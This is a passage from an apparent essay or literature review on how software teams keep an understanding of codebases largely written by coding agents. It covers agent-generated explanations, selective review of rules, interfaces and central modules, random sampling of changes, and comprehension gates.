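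Working code is therefore poor evidence that its developer understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers used an agent on an unfamiliar codebase. One passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few tests but explained their solution well. None of these experiments measured knowledge of a large system's architecture, and the models in the Balepur and Oertel experiments were weak by current standards. Stronger agents write better code, but they also leave people with less to write, so developers may still end up with working code they don't understand.

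### Explanations on demand

If an agent can explain any module within a minute, a team may not need to remember how each one works. Tavantzis and colleagues point out that developers have always used libraries they didn't fully understand. A gap in one person's knowledge does no harm if the team can fill it when necessary. Suppose the shop's paid orders stop shipping. Even if nobody knew about the SQL string in `storage/billing`, an agent could find it by searching for everything that changes an order's status, then explain that it bypasses the code that notifies the warehouse.

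This works best when the team can test the explanation. In the shipping incident, the developers can correct the suspect line and see whether orders go out again. An explanation of why the code has three layers is harder to test, and a model may invent a plausible reason where none exists. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code. In *RepoProbe*, models' answers about architecture were clear more often than they were correct. Someone with no theory of the program is unlikely to notice such a mistake.

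When there is a new requirement, such as the shop selling in Japan, an agent can list the necessary changes, but people still have to choose the design. One practitioner cited by Tavantzis and colleagues accepts generated explanations as a starting point but says they are "not a substitute for the team deciding what it believes".

### Reading only part of the code

Teams that can't read everything have several ways to choose what to read. The one that takes the least reading is to review only changed rules and new exceptions. Someone has to approve these anyway, and Böckeler found them a good place to start a review. Reviewers can learn this way that a rule is wrong or that agents keep avoiding it, but they won't find a duplicate function or an overloaded module, because neither needs an exception.

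Interfaces are a good thing to read next. Of the 472 discussions in the OpenStack study, 69 concerned interfaces, and the mistake Parnas found in his own second design was also in an interface. In the shop, a person who read only the public functions of `service/billing` would see `getPaymentRow` and could ask why it returns a database row. Some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review write the function signatures and types themselves and leave the rest to the agent, which keeps a person involved in the design. The evidence shows that interfaces contain faults worth finding, but it doesn't show that reading interfaces alone is enough.

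A team can also start with the files that many others depend on. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that ranks changes by how central the affected modules are in the dependency graph. Even a one-line change to a default timeout would rank high if many modules rely on it. The proposal is untested, and the ranking would miss any dependency that the graph misses. When the shop replaced an import of `service/billing` with an event, the graph stopped showing that dependency, although it still existed.

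The best support for selective reading comes from Paixao and colleagues' data. The 731 changes they classed as significant made up 4% of all the reviews, so a team could have a program flag such changes and have a person discuss the structure of each one. Developers usually acted on architectural feedback when they got it. In their 2017 paper, the researchers recommend automatic warnings when a change makes the structure worse. However, discussion is only correlated with better structure, and developers may have discussed the changes that were easiest to improve.

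All these methods direct attention to places where someone already expects trouble, but a random sample can also find problems elsewhere. If 2% of changes contain a design problem, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. If the reader recognises only two thirds of the problems, roughly the rate for unseen code in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, the chance of finding one in 150 changes falls to 87%. Sampling is a poor way to catch any particular fault, but it can show what the rules are missing, as the seven comments in the OpenStack sample showed how much the keyword search had missed.

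Many practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection want humans to approve only risky changes and automated checks to cover routine ones. Others warn that reviewers who look only at intent and architecture stop learning how the code behaves. The researchers present both views as hypotheses to test.

Some teams protect understanding more directly with what Tavantzis and colleagues call a comprehension gate, which requires a developer to explain a change before it goes into the codebase. One practitioner suggests an agent that quizzes the developer and blocks the commit until the answers are good enough. Balepur and colleagues didn't test a gate, but they found that the students who engaged least also understood least, which makes the idea plausible. For architecture, the questions could be about how modules connect instead of individual lines. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 16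 people in which showing an agent's project as a graph shifted developers' understanding towards the relationships between the project's components.
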